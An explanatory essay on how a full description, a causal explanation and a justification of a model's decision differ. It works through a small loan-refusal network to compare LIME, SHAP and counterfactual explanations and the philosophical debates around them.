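# Full Descriptions, Causal Explanations and Justifications of a Model's Decisions

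## What is being compared: full description, causal explanation and justification

A full description, a causal explanation and a justification are three kinds of answer to why a model made a decision. A model here is a program that has learned from past cases how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as an approval or a refusal. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant and she asks why. The bank could give her a full description, which is everything the model computed, down to the last multiplication. It could give her a causal explanation by telling her which facts about her made the difference, for example that she had missed two payments. Or it could justify the refusal by giving reasons why it was right: people with her record often fail to repay, lenders may lawfully take that into account, and a loan she cannot repay would also harm her.

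A bank may be able to give one of these answers and not the others. For example, it may have every number in its model without knowing which facts led to a decision, or know exactly which facts did and have no good reason for relying on them. This raises the questions of how much causal detail a justification needs and whether any amount could be enough to show that a decision was right. These questions matter in practice because the usual methods for explaining models identify or estimate causes, while the *decision subject*, the person the institution is making a decision about, often wants to know whether the decision was fair.

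### A model small enough to work through

Take a bank whose model uses three facts about an applicant: monthly income *i* in thousands of euros, the number of missed payments *m*, and a postcode flag *p*, which is 1 if the bank has marked the applicant's area as risky and 0 if it has not. The model is a neural network, which means that it passes its inputs through simple computing units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results together and then adds a constant called a bias. This network has three such units between input and output (its hidden units), and each of them replaces a negative result with zero:

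- first unit: max(0, 3 − *i*)
- second unit: max(0, *m* − 1)
- third unit: max(0, *m* + *p* − 2)

The score is the sum of the three units' outputs, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 3 or more. Ana earns 2,000 euros a month, has missed two payments and lives in a flagged postcode, so *i* = 2, *m* = 2 and *p* = 1. The first unit gives 3 − 2 = 1, the second 2 − 1 = 1 and the third 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Her score is 3, so the bank refuses her.

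A *complete listing* of a model contains every parameter and operation the model uses to turn an input into an output, whether or not anyone can follow it. Parameters are the numbers set during training. In Ana's model, they are the weights, the biases and the threshold for refusal, and they fit in a small table.

| Hidden unit | Weight on *i* | Weight on *m* | Weight on *p* | Bias | Output weight |
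|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

That makes 16 numbers: nine input weights, three biases, three output weights and the threshold of 3. Anyone who has these numbers and knows to multiply, add, replace negatives with zero and compare the total with the threshold can reproduce every decision the model would make.

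Large models have billions of parameters, and the largest that the public can download have trillions. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download, run and adapt (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). The French company Mistral released the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Anyone can therefore download a complete listing of a very large model for free. Reading Kimi K3's parameters aloud at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

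Lenders do not usually need anything this large. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, notes that financial institutions often choose models simple enough for their own staff to work with. But he also argues that an applicant would gain little even if the lender disclosed the source code, weights and training data, because somebody would still have to connect them to her case before she could act on them.

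### From a listing to an account of the parts

A *mechanistic account* describes a model's internal parts, what each does, and how they work together to produce the output. The idea comes from the philosophy of science. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) follows the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation.

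For Ana's network such an account is short. The first unit measures how far income falls below 3,000 euros. The second counts missed payments beyond the first. The third combines missed payments with the postcode. A flagged postcode adds exactly one point to the score of anyone who has missed two or more payments, and nothing to the score of anyone who has missed fewer. All of this follows from the 16 numbers, but someone had to work it out because it can't be read from any one of them.

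That work is hard in a large network, partly because neurons (the units of the network), parameters and other structural components "often fail to map cleanly onto functionally meaningful roles", as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) puts it. For example, networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, describes this problem as polysemanticity. Nobody could label such a neuron "this unit measures the shortfall in income", as one can in Ana's case. So few people have a mechanistic account of even part of a large model, although anyone with the file has its complete listing.

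In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli distinguishes three kinds of access that a system may allow. A system is *tractable* if it is a closed set of operations that a machine can compute. Every technical system is tractable, so in this weak sense even the most opaque network is a "mathematical glass box", a phrase Zerilli takes from Leslie. A system is *intelligible* if a trained person can inspect how it works, perhaps piece by piece. It is *fathomable* if a person can take in the whole model at once. Zerilli borrows a test for this from Lipton: whether someone could start from the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

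Simple linear regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of a few inputs, meets all three criteria. Long lists of rules and random forests (large collections of decision trees) are tractable and intelligible but too big to hold in mind. The image-recognition networks in Zerilli's table are only tractable, and he puts human beings in the same row.

Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, meaning that each input adds to the output in fixed proportion, and fathomability to linearity together with a small number of inputs. Ana's network is a mild counterexample. It is not linear, since its units cut off at zero and the effect of the postcode depends on missed payments, yet anyone can step through it in a minute. Whether someone can step through a model seems a better test of fathomability than whether it is linear, and by that test her network is fathomable. This makes it a useful example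 here, but also unlike the systems that people worry about. Zerilli argues that a justification often does not require this kind of access.

### Causes, and the methods that report them

A *causal explanation* states which factors made a difference to an output and how the output would change if they changed. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, recommends Halpern and Pearl's formal test for whether an event is an actual cause of an outcome. In Miller's informal version, an event is an actual cause if both it and the outcome occurred, the outcome would not have occurred if the event had gone differently, and the stated cause contains nothing irrelevant.

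Ana's postcode flag qualifies as a causal explanation of her refusal. The flag was 1 and the bank refused her. If the flag had been 0, the third unit would have given 0, her score would have been 2, and she would have got the loan. The explanation is also a single fact, so it has no irrelevant parts to remove. The bank can find this out without looking at the hidden units, by changing the flag and running the model again. A causal explanation can therefore take much less work than a mechanistic account, but it does have to concern causes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes identifying the processes that produce a result from merely describing statistical correlations. The bank's refusal of many people from Ana's part of town is a correlation, and it would hold even in a model with no postcode input if incomes there were low.

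Miller uses the term "causal attribution" for extracting a chain of causes and displaying it. This becomes explanation only when someone selects from the chain what the listener needs, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect a lay user to interpret the chain alone.

Most tools in explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, produce *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method generates after the model has been trained. Three kinds are very common in lending, and Górski illustrates all of them.

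A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its share in an output, for instance that an age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. SHAP is a well-known method of this type. A *surrogate model* is a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one, either for all inputs or only for those near one case, and then interpreted in its place. The popular method LIME fits a surrogate around a single case and takes its attributions from that. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses the standard example: the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. An algorithm usually finds such a change by searching for an altered application that reverses the decision while staying as similar as possible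 to the original. Any of these methods can be applied to Ana's case, but each leaves something out.

*Fidelity* is how well an explanation agrees with what the model does. A complete listing has perfect fidelity because it is the model. Fidelity isn't guaranteed for a post-hoc explanation, and Górski warns that what end users receive is not always faithful to the original.

### Justification and reasons

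A *justification* gives reasons why a decision, or the use of a system, is right or permissible. Biran and Cotton used a similar definition in their 2017 survey of work on explanation in machine learning. As Miller reports it, a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily aim to explain the actual process of deciding. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, quote the original wording, which says that a justification "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". On this definition, a bank could justify refusing Ana by citing her income and payment record without mentioning the postcode, even though the postcode made a difference. Whether such a justification is acceptable is one of the main points of dispute.

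"Reason" also has two senses. Philosophers distinguish a *normative reason*, a consideration that counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acted on it, from a *motivating reason*, the consideration for which an agent in fact acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. There would still be a good reason for the tax, but she would not have acted on it. Similarly, if Ana's missed payments do count in favour of refusing her a loan, a loan officer who refuses her out of dislike has a normative reason to refuse but does not act on it.

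With a network, it is less clear who has the motivating reasons. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, does not place them in the AI system. He argues that to explain its own reasoning, a system would need far more moral autonomy than anyone now attributes to AI. He adds that people currently want the humans who use a system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. On this view, the bank must explain the decisions it bases on the network.

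Writers also disagree about whether a justification concerns the use of a model as a whole or a particular decision. Huang and Grote reserve the word for the use of a model as a whole, across everyone it might be used to assess. They divide justification into an epistemic part, which concerns whether the model is reliable, and a moral part, which concerns fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being. On their scheme, a decision subject who wants her own refusal revoked is seeking contestability rather than justification. They acknowledge Dishaw's opposing view that the justification of an algorithmic decision must convey the reasons for that particular decision. The definition above covers both kinds of justification because a bank may have to justify both its use of the model and its decision about Ana.

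### One word for three things

People confuse the three answers mainly because they call all of them explanations. *Asking Why in AI* opens with the common definition of an explanation as a reason or justification that someone gives for an action or belief, which already merges two of the three. The question "why?" is also ambiguous. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who says it can mean either "how come?", which asks for a process, or "what for?", which asks for a purpose. Planets are round because of physics, and ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them that way. Müller applies a similar distinction to a rejected credit card application, where the person who asks why wants a justification in terms of reasons, not just a causal explanation. The two distinctions differ slightly, because a purpose is not always a justification. "To keep a certain group of people out"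 would explain what the postcode flag is for without justifying its use.

The confusion is older than neural networks. Many early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, generated explanations by putting their rules into words. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), this proved inadequate and developers turned to justifications, meaning arguments for why the system had made a particular decision. The review suggests that the earlier output should have been called "knowledge verbalization". It was closer to reading out part of a complete listing. The review also raises the concern that justifications can end up serving persuasion.

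*Explaining Explanations* (2018) offered a set of definitions to standardise the field, but eight years later Knoks and Slavkovik find that AI researchers still have not converged on what "explanation" and "justification" mean. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), for example, uses "justification" for any explanation intended to address a specific decision or group of decisions, as opposed to "teaching" someone about the system more broadly. By that usage, merely telling Ana that her postcode added a point to her score would be a justification.

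The distinction between explanation and justification matters because institutions use explanations as justifications. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, describe people defending the use of an AI system as trustworthy because it is explainable, and defending single decisions by producing the explanation. They find both practices questionable because an explanation can mislead or fail to inform, and even a good one does not make the use of the system justifiable. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists separate duties. An institution should be able to state which inputs and procedures influenced an outcome, why the standard it applied is just, how the person can have the outcome corrected or reviewed, and who approved and supervises the judgment. Meeting one of these duties does not automatically meet the rest. Attributing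 a third of the decision against Ana to her postcode would partly meet the first duty, but the bank would still have to justify counting her postcode at all.

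## What surrogate models and counterfactuals report, and what they leave out

By Miller's test, Ana's postcode flag was an actual cause of the bank's refusal. The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation must include a rule for what happens when the cause changes, as well as the cause itself. His account is called interventionist because it defines causes by the results of changing things. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) presents it as one of three philosophical accounts of explanation that could guide people who build explanation tools.

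On this account, X is a cause of Y if an intervention that changes X also changes Y. An intervention must alone determine the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. It must also affect Y only through X and be statistically independent of anything that causes Y by another route. A clerk who edits Ana's postcode flag from 1 to 0 and reruns the model meets these conditions. Moving house would not meet them, because it might also change Ana's job and therefore her income. The clerk's test therefore shows the flag's effect within the model, but it doesn't show how Ana's score would change if she moved.

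Woodward then sets minimal conditions for explaining why Y has its value. The explanation needs a generalisation that relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement of X's actual value. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must yield the actual value of Y and the correct, different value of Y for at least one intervention on X. For example, we can explain Ana's score with the generalisation that an applicant with an income of 2,000 euros and two missed payments scores 2 plus the flag, and the fact that Ana's flag is 1. This explanation meets the conditions because it yields her score of 3 and correctly yields 2 for a flag of 0. One correct alternative is enough to meet the conditions, but Buijsman stresses that a good explanation answers a wide range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

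The cause to cite also depends on the comparison the person has in mind. Buijsman draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that people who ask "why this?" usually mean "why this rather than that?". If Ana asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the answer could mention her income, her missed payments or her postcode. But if she asks why the bank refused her and approved her cousin, who has the same income and the same two missed payments but lives in an unflagged area, the answer has to be her postcode. Buijsman points out that current explanation tools don't let users specify the comparison.

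### LIME: a linear model for one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any model without looking inside. If *f* is the model and *x* is the single case in question, LIME looks for a simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

where L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. In the usual version, *g* is a linear model with a limited number of features, and L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

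L = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with πₓ(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *z* is an altered copy of the case and *z*′ is a simplified version of that copy. For a text, *z*′ might record only which words are present. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as its distance from the original grows. The program makes many altered copies, runs the model on each, weights the results by similarity to the original, picks a few features and fits the linear model to them by least squares.

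For Ana, the program would vary her income, missed payments and flag and record the score each time. None of the three hidden units cuts off at zero as long as the copies have an income of at most 3,000 euros, at least one missed payment, and missed payments and flag that add up to 2 or more. Within those limits the network is exactly linear:

(3 − *i*) + (*m* − 1) + (*m* + *p* − 2) = −*i* + 2*m* + *p*

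So LIME could exactly recover the network's behaviour near Ana. Each extra thousand euros takes one point off her score, each missed payment adds two, and the flag adds one.

Ben is another applicant from a flagged postcode, but he earns 4,000 euros and has never missed a payment, so *i* = 4, *m* = 0 and *p* = 1. All three units give zero for him, and still do if any one of his inputs changes by one step. The local model for Ben therefore has a slope of zero for every input. The postcode matters near Ana but not near Ben, so a single figure for how much the bank relies on postcodes would mislead at least one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

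Ana's formula leaves out the limits within which it is accurate. An applicant with no flag, an income of 6,000 euros and four missed payments scores 5 in the network, and the bank refuses him. The formula gives him −6 + 8 + 0 = 2, which would be an approval. The formula also leaves out the fact that a flag only counts against people who have missed at least two payments.

The result also depends on how far from the case the copies go. If Ana's missed payments and flag stay the same and her income runs from 1,000 to 5,000 euros in steps of 1,000, the scores are 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2, because the first unit cuts off at 3,000. With σ set to 1 (a thousand euros), the fitted slope for income is about −0.95. If all five copies count equally, the slope is −0.5 and income looks about half as important, though both calculations are correct. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations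 without Opening the Black Box*, likewise found that local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when the model has only one variable. LIME can at least estimate how well its linear model fits the copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that estimate.

### SHAP: each input's share of the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a method from game theory, where Shapley values share out a payoff among players who earned it together. Features take the place of players, and the model's output takes the place of the payoff. The share of feature *j* is

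φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ *v*(S with *j*) − *v*(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term *v*(S) is the output when the model knows only the features in S. SHAP defines it as the expected output given those features, which in practice means averaging over other people's data. It is easier to follow with a single reference applicant who supplies the values of all features outside S.

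Suppose the reference applicant earns 3,000 euros, has no missed payments and lives in an unflagged area, and her score is 0. We can change her features to Ana's one at a time and record how much each change adds to the score. There are six possible orders for making these changes.

| Order of changes | Income | Missed payments | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payments, postcode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
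| Income, postcode, payments | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments, income, postcode | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payments, postcode, income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode, income, payments | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Postcode, payments, income | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **1** | **1.5** | **0.5** |

The shares add up to 3, the difference between Ana's score and the reference applicant's. The postcode gets only half a point, even though Ana's score would fall by a whole point if the clerk cleared the flag. That point is added only when missed payments and a flag occur together, so the Shapley formula splits it evenly between them.

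Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing an output into a sum of shares has three properties. The shares must add up to the output (*local accuracy*), a missing feature must get no share (*missingness*), and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more (*consistency*). They also showed that LIME does not produce these shares with its usual settings, but would with a particular choice of weights. The theorem applies only once someone has fixed what a missing feature means, here by choosing a reference applicant, so it does not show that 0.5 is the right share for Ana's postcode. If the reference applicant has an income of 3,000 euros and a clean record but lives in a flagged area, Ana's shares become 1 for income, 2 for missed payments and 0 for postcode. If the reference applicant has an income of 3,000 euros and two missed payments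 but lives in an unflagged area, they become 1, 0 and 1. The bank could therefore report that the postcode contributed nothing, half a point or one point, and each report would satisfy all three properties.

Attributions also describe the model, not the world it makes predictions about. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals can all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose the total on a payslip is regular pay plus a one-off bonus, and only regular pay is related to repayment. A good model would subtract the bonus from the total. The attribution would then give the bonus a share of the score, even though the bonus alone doesn't help predict repayment. That attribution would correctly report what the model uses, but a loan officer would be wrong to conclude from it that bonuses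 make people unreliable.

### What users cannot infer from an attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model's output would change if a feature changed. People often use them this way, for example by inferring that a higher income should help because income has a positive share in the refusal. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function.

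The bank's network can illustrate the problem if income can take any value. Imagine a second bank whose model differs only in how it treats income. The income part of its score rises from 0.5 at 1,500 euros to 1 at Ana's 2,000 and 1.5 at 2,500, then drops to 0 at 3,000. In both models, the income part is 1 at Ana's income and 0 at the reference income of 3,000, so SHAP gives her income a share of 1 in both. A small raise would lower her score at her own bank but increase it at the second, and the attribution doesn't show this difference.

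The general theorem treats this as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know whether a model behaves in one way or another when a feature changes slightly, and decides by looking only at the attribution. The test's specificity is the lowest probability, across all models of the first kind, that the user correctly sticks with the first hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all models of the second kind, that the user correctly rejects it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

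specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No test based on the attribution can beat tossing a coin without looking at the model, because the coin toss already reaches the bound. The proof needs reference data from outside the small range that the user is asking about. It also needs a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, there is a model that has both.

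This is a worst-case result, and the models banks train may not be worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in other models. For a very simple family of curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tried to tell from attributions whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. LIME and two methods based on the model's slopes could do better on simple tables of data, but not on images.

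Ana's Shapley values correctly divide up the gap between her and the reference applicant, but the theorem shows that she should not use them to decide what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made a similar inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend settling on the question first and then running the model repeatedly with the feature changed, which takes a few seconds in Ana's case.

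### Counterfactuals: the nearest application that the bank would approve

Counterfactual explanations answer the question about change directly. Wachter and colleagues proposed them as a way to help people understand, contest or reverse a decision without having to follow a model's internal logic. The algorithm's search for an altered application *x*′ takes this form:

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

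where *y*′ is the output the person would have liked and *d* is the distance from the real application. In practice the algorithm increases λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a starting point:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which measures how far people's values typically are from the median. Dividing by it gives less weight to a change in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain.

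Suppose the bank records income in whole thousands. Three single changes would each have got Ana her loan:

- an income of 3,000 euros, which gives a score of 2
- one missed payment instead of two, which gives a score of 1
- an unflagged postcode, which gives a score of 2

(If the bank recorded every euro, one more euro of income would be enough, since Ana is exactly on the threshold.) All three statements are true, and each passes Woodward's test for a cause. But whoever picks which one to tell Ana decides what she learns, and each would lead her to do something different. After hearing the first she might look for a better job, and after the second she would take care to pay on time. Only the third would give her a reason to complain to the bank.

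The distance formula can't make this choice without a scale for each feature. The median absolute deviation of a yes-or-no feature is zero unless applicants are split exactly in half, because otherwise most of them share the median value. The formula would then divide by zero, so somebody at the bank has to choose another number for the postcode flag. That number determines whether the postcode counts as the nearest change or never appears in a counterfactual.

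Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters, using a small network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average predicted grade. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, ordinary squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and race changed to white. The distance above kept the grade average at 3.3, but raised the exam score to 33.5 and also changed race to white. Before the researchers restricted race to its two recorded values, the algorithm had also produced fractional and negative values for race.

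These explanations revealed that the model relied on race when they were given for the Black students, but the final explanations for the white students mentioned only the exam. Wachter and colleagues correctly conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, if the bank tells Ana that an income of 3,000 euros would have been enough, she doesn't learn whether her postcode counted. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps as long as whoever compiles the list doesn't leave out the embarrassing ones.

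### Some causes or all of them

In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) asks how much causal information a person is guaranteed to get from counterfactuals. He applies a version of Woodward's definition, under which an input causes the output if some change to it would change the output while all the other inputs stay fixed. He distinguishes the guarantee that counterfactuals always provide some genuine causal information from the guarantee that they provide all of it.

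Counterfactuals satisfy the first guarantee. If a counterfactual flips the decision by changing a single input, that input is a cause. If it changes several, Baron treats the group as one variable, and the group is a cause. In the nearest counterfactual, every changed input contributes to the flip, because undoing a change that didn't contribute would bring the altered application closer to the original.

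The second guarantee fails because the algorithm searches for the nearest change. If one input flips the decision only at a distant value and another flips it at a close one, the algorithm returns only the close one. Baron imagines a bank that deliberately builds its distance measure so that changes to race always count as larger than changes to anything else. Its customers would receive true counterfactuals but never learn that race had affected the decision. Methods that return only changes a person could realistically make also hide the influence of race and age, even without bad intent, because people cannot change either.

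Inputs can also be causes only in combination. Ana has a neighbour with the same flag and the same two missed payments who earns 1,000 euros. Her score is 4. Either clearing her flag or raising her income to 2,000 euros would bring it to 3, and the bank would still refuse her. Both changes together would bring it to 2, and the bank would approve her. So her postcode was part of a cause of the refusal, although clearing the flag alone would not have changed the decision. An income of 3,000 euros would also have been enough, but an explanation that mentions only that leaves out the postcode's role.

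Baron proposes supplementing counterfactuals with a systematic search for causes. Three inputs form only seven groups to test, but 20 form more than a million, and the search has to cover every combination of values for each group. Complete causal information is therefore easy to get for the model Ana's bank uses, but getting it for a larger model takes much more computation, even for someone who can run the model as often as they like. Baron argues that without a guarantee that the information is complete, Ana cannot tell whether contesting the decision is worthwhile.

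Buijsman objects instead that a counterfactual gives only one alternative case, whereas Woodward's conditions require a generalisation. "With an income of 3,000 euros you would have got the loan" does not tell Ana what would happen at 2,500 euros, or at 3,000 euros with a third missed payment. The local formula −*i* + 2*m* + *p* does better, as long as she also knows the limits within which it holds. So while Baron wants an explanation to list every cause, Buijsman wants the rule by which the output depends on them.

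### Different networks with the same explanations

The explanations so far concern only inputs and outputs. A mechanistic account also covers the parts in between, so two networks with identical outputs can have different mechanistic accounts, even though the other explanations would be the same for both. For example, we can replace the first hidden unit of the bank's network, max(0, 3 − *i*), with max(0, 6 − 2*i*) and change its output weight from 1 to 1/2. Every applicant still gets exactly the same score, because half of max(0, 6 − 2*i*) is max(0, 3 − *i*).

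LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search use only the scores that the model returns, so with the same settings they give identical results for both networks. Designers of attribution methods consider this desirable. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes an axiom called implementation invariance, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires identical attributions for any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs. The axiom makes sense for someone who only wants to assign credit or blame to the inputs. Ana would get the same treatment from either network, so it is hard to see why she should care which one the bank uses.

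An engineer might care about the difference between the two networks. For Ana, the first unit gives 1 in the original network and 2 in the new one. If the engineer adds 1 to that number, her score rises by 1 in the original but by only half a point in the new network. By Woodward's standard, the two networks have different internal causal structures, although every intervention on the inputs has the same result in both. The difference is trivial here, but two large networks could give the same output for every input and still process a postcode in quite different places. That would matter to anyone trying to remove the postcode's influence by editing the network, and no explanation based only on inputs and outputs could help them.

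One can also doubt, on philosophical grounds, that there are causes inside a network. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes machine learning models as "always mathematical in nature", and it is odd to say that one number causes another. The 1 in Ana's file does not seem to cause her score of 3 any more than 2 + 1 causes 3. Baron himself notes that a counterfactual can be true without being causal. If 13 had not been prime, it would have had factors other than one and itself, but mathematical objects cannot be causes. A diamond would not be hard if its molecules did not form a tight lattice, but the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it.

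Yet Baron still treats machine learning models as having causal structure, with good reason. The bank runs a program on a computer, and when the clerk edits the file and runs the program again, a different result appears on the screen. This is a physical process, not just an abstract function, so Woodward's conditions apply to it. When people say that the postcode caused the score "in the model", they may mean this process, or they may be using "cause" loosely for the way one number depends on another in the function. Either way, Ana learns the same thing about what would have changed the result. The strict sense of "cause" matters more for a complete list of the model's operations, because such a list amounts to a proof that Ana's inputs yield 3. A proof shows that the result had to follow, but it doesn't identify what made the difference.

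### Is a simplified surrogate false?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has a more basic objection to surrogate models. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes her 2019 argument that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. The methods' inventors do not really dispute this. Ribeiro and colleagues write that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a complete description of the model, and Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

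Mathematical proofs also support Rudin. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that finding explanations that are both easy to interpret and faithful is typically NP-hard or worse. This means that no known algorithm solves the general problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Oh still defends post-hoc methods, but concedes that strong guarantees of fidelity are available only in very restricted cases.

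Rudin's objection overlooks that a statement can be simpler than a model and still entirely true if it covers fewer cases. Ana's formula has no hidden units or cut-offs and gives many applicants the wrong score, but it is exactly right near Ana. It becomes false only when someone applies it outside its limits, for example to the applicant with an income of 6,000 euros. Rudin's argument is therefore decisive against the claim that a surrogate matches the model everywhere, but much weaker against a surrogate that comes with a correct statement of where it applies. For a large network, however, usually nobody knows those limits.

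Philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that this uncertainty leads to a regress, because a person who uses a surrogate to understand a model needs a reason to believe the surrogate, and any tool that provides the reason needs checking too. Buijsman replies that counterfactuals and feature attributions do not have this problem, since they correctly represent part of the model's behaviour. He accepts that the fidelity of linear approximations and decision trees is open to question. But anyone with access can check it without a further explanation, by running the surrogate and the model on the same cases and counting how often they agree. Ana has no access, so she has to trust the bank's count.

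Other defenders accept that surrogates are false but deny that this matters. Scientists often use false models. Students learn something about gases from Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, even though the law fits a model in which molecules are infinitely small and never collide. Hatherley and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Páez to argue that explanations of models may work the same way. They add that human experts often give explanations that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on these explanations anyway. In their view, doctors who can predict how a system's output would change with its input have some causal understanding of the system, even if the explanation that helped them does not reproduce its internal workings.

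Páez argues that toy surrogate models, which are surrogates simple enough for non-experts, don't fit either of the two standard forms of idealisation. *Galilean* idealisation distorts things to make a calculation possible, and scientists hope to remove the distortions later. Removing all the distortions from a surrogate would only bring back the model it was supposed to explain. *Aristotelian* idealisation strips away everything that makes no difference and keeps the true causes. Páez argues that surrogates do not do this either, because many different surrogates can be equally accurate while using different features, and there is no ground truth to choose between them. He concludes that surrogates are tools whose value depends on whether they help particular people use a system and draw correct inferences about it.

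One of his examples is a checklist that Jung and colleagues made for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Using 165,000 cases, they found that a rule based only on age and previous failures to appear in court did as well as random forests with 64 features. This is a good reason to consider using the checklist instead of the forests, but it is weak evidence that the checklist explains them, since two methods can perform equally well and still treat individual defendants differently.

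Páez's point about ground truth also seems too strong. There is a fact about which features matter to the model, even though equally accurate surrogates can differ on this, and the clerk can discover it by changing a feature and running the model again. In at least one case, a surrogate fits the Aristotelian description. Ana's formula leaves out the cut-offs at zero, which make no difference near her, and keeps everything that does. It seems better to judge a simplification by whether what it omits makes a difference to the person's question than by perfect fidelity or usefulness.

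Oh's defence distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it models, and it covers only science. A biologist who gets a false but suggestive explanation of a model can form a hypothesis about cells and test it in the laboratory. If the hypothesis holds up, the flaws in the explanation no longer matter much. Ana wants to know what the bank's model did with her application, not why people in general fail to repay loans, so no experiment on borrowers could make up for a false answer.

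A surrogate with high fidelity can also leave out the factor that decided a case. Suppose all applicants earn at least 1,000 euros, recorded in whole thousands, and a surrogate for the bank's network refuses anyone with three or more missed payments, and anyone with two who earns 2,000 euros or less. This rule ignores postcodes, but it reproduces all the network's decisions except those for people in unflagged areas who earn exactly 2,000 euros and have missed exactly two payments, whom the network approves. If one applicant in a hundred is in that position, the rule has a fidelity of 99%. It also gets Ana's refusal right. But among these applicants, the postcode decides the outcome only for those with Ana's income and number of missed payments. If the bank gave her this rule as its explanation, it would leave out the only thing that separated her from her cousin.

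## Experiments on models: how complete and how accurate existing accounts are

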